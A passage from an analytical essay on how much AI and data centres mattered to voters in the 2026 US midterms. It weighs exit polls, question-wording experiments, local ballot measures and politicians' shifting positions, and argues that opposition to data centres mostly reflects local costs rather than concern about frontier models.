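Buchanan gave his figure in conversation, and Mills does not report the question's wording, but other polls make the figure believable. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose AI as their most important issue and 3% chose it second, while 29% put the cost of living first. Reason reports that in an NBC poll shortly before the election, 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country.

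Both results can be right because voters could call any number of issues a major factor but could name only one as the main driver of their vote. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) lists the other leading answers from NBC's exit poll. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90% of voters, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%. Including data centres, at 56%, the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major factors. When CBS News (2026) asked voters to pick a single top issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

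People also tend to agree that something influenced them when a question assumes that it did. Lundry describes a test of this by the polling company TrueDot.ai, which surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October. It asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said that data centres had influenced their vote.

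OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in making data centres look unimportant to voters, which is a reason to be careful with the individual figures. But because respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, the 24-point gap between the halves is hard to explain by anything except the questions. Both 57% and 33% may be wrong. The direct question encourages people to say data centres had some influence, while the yes-or-no question may lead people to dismiss a minor one.

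The news organisations' exit polls may also be less independent of one another than they appear. NBC and CBS both reported that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, and the AP Voter Poll put the share at about three quarters. About one in four voters in the AP poll called AI data centres "crucial", which matches NBC's 23%. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) reports that one firm, SSRS, polled tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets, including the Associated Press. If NBC and CBS used the same interviews, the three outlets' agreement shows only that they reported the same poll correctly.

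### Whether opinion changed votes

Voters can call an issue a major factor even if it did not change their vote. CBS News found that most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one in their area, and they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reported somewhat stronger evidence of an effect. In its August survey of 1,000 adults, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. However, the direction of influence is uncertain, because Trump had strongly promoted data centres and some voters may have turned against them because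 they disliked him.

Even a small effect could matter in a close race. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, beat Jon Husted by about five points in Ohio's Senate election after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". If 3% of voters had switched from Husted to Brown over data centres, the margin would have moved by six points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, but nobody has shown that so many did. Reason calls 2026 a data centre election but reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Democrats found it hard to stand out on the issue because candidates in both parties had turned against data centres.

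Politicians' behaviour is better evidence that public opinion mattered. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, promised in 2025 to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". A year later he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres, but he still lost the election. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also became more sceptical of data centres and won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

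Opinion on AI itself was harder to express with a vote, because many people saw little difference between the parties on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. The poll found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but this did not lead to confidence in Democrats. Voters who wanted strict testing of frontier models might have been unable to express that preference by choosing between two candidates if neither or both promised it.

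AI was a low priority for voters, but when Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians lose few votes by ignoring what voters want on a low-priority issue, which gives well-funded interests more room to influence policy. According to Mills, the political network Leading the Future announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in 2025. Its supporters include Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, and it backed candidates in both parties.

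### Data centres as a stand-in for AI

The exit-poll question that produced the 56% is a poor guide to opinion on frontier models, and accounts differ on what it asked about. CBS News writes of "AI data centers", which would make it a question about buildings. Lundry writes of "AI and data centers", in which case voters who cared only about electricity bills and voters who cared only about rogue agents could both answer "major", and the results would not distinguish them.

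Voters' reasons for opposing data centres suggest that most were thinking of local effects. The researchers in The Conversation asked people to explain their opposition in their own words:

| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

In TrueDot's survey, the most common worry was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid (15% each) and water use (13%). If the 56% of voters who called the issue major had the same worries in the same proportions, about 8% of all voters (15% of 56%) would have been worried mainly about harms from AI. This is a rough guess, since those voters may have had different worries from everyone else. The harms could include lost jobs or deepfakes as well as anything specific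 to frontier models.

Opposition to data centres also depends on how close they are. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% opposed them in their own town. People worried about what a frontier model can do would have little reason to object more to a data centre in their own town than to one elsewhere.

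The same pattern appeared on local ballots. Lundry counted 47 measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won all but one, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. That side did best in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres in their area, averaging 81%. It averaged 51% on measures that only created a procedure, such as a public vote on large developments. These results are firmer evidence than a poll because people cast real votes, some of which overturned decisions by their own councils. But the measures did not let voters require safety tests or incident reports.

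Fear of AI adds to the opposition to data centres. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) links that opposition mainly to the cost of living, but also to worries about jobs and human agency. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued at the Newsweek event that wider anxieties about AI influence how people see the buildings. One respondent quoted in The Conversation wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which comes close to asking for pre-deployment approval. Still, in the Annenberg centre's surveys, opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in four months while demand for AI regulation barely changed, which suggests that the two are separate attitudes.

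Researchers writing in The Conversation conclude that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on the agenda in Congress. They may be right about AI regulation broadly, but the incentive to regulate frontier models is weaker. Congress could address many of these voters' concerns by making data centres pay for their own power and limiting their water use, without placing any duty on the companies that train models there.
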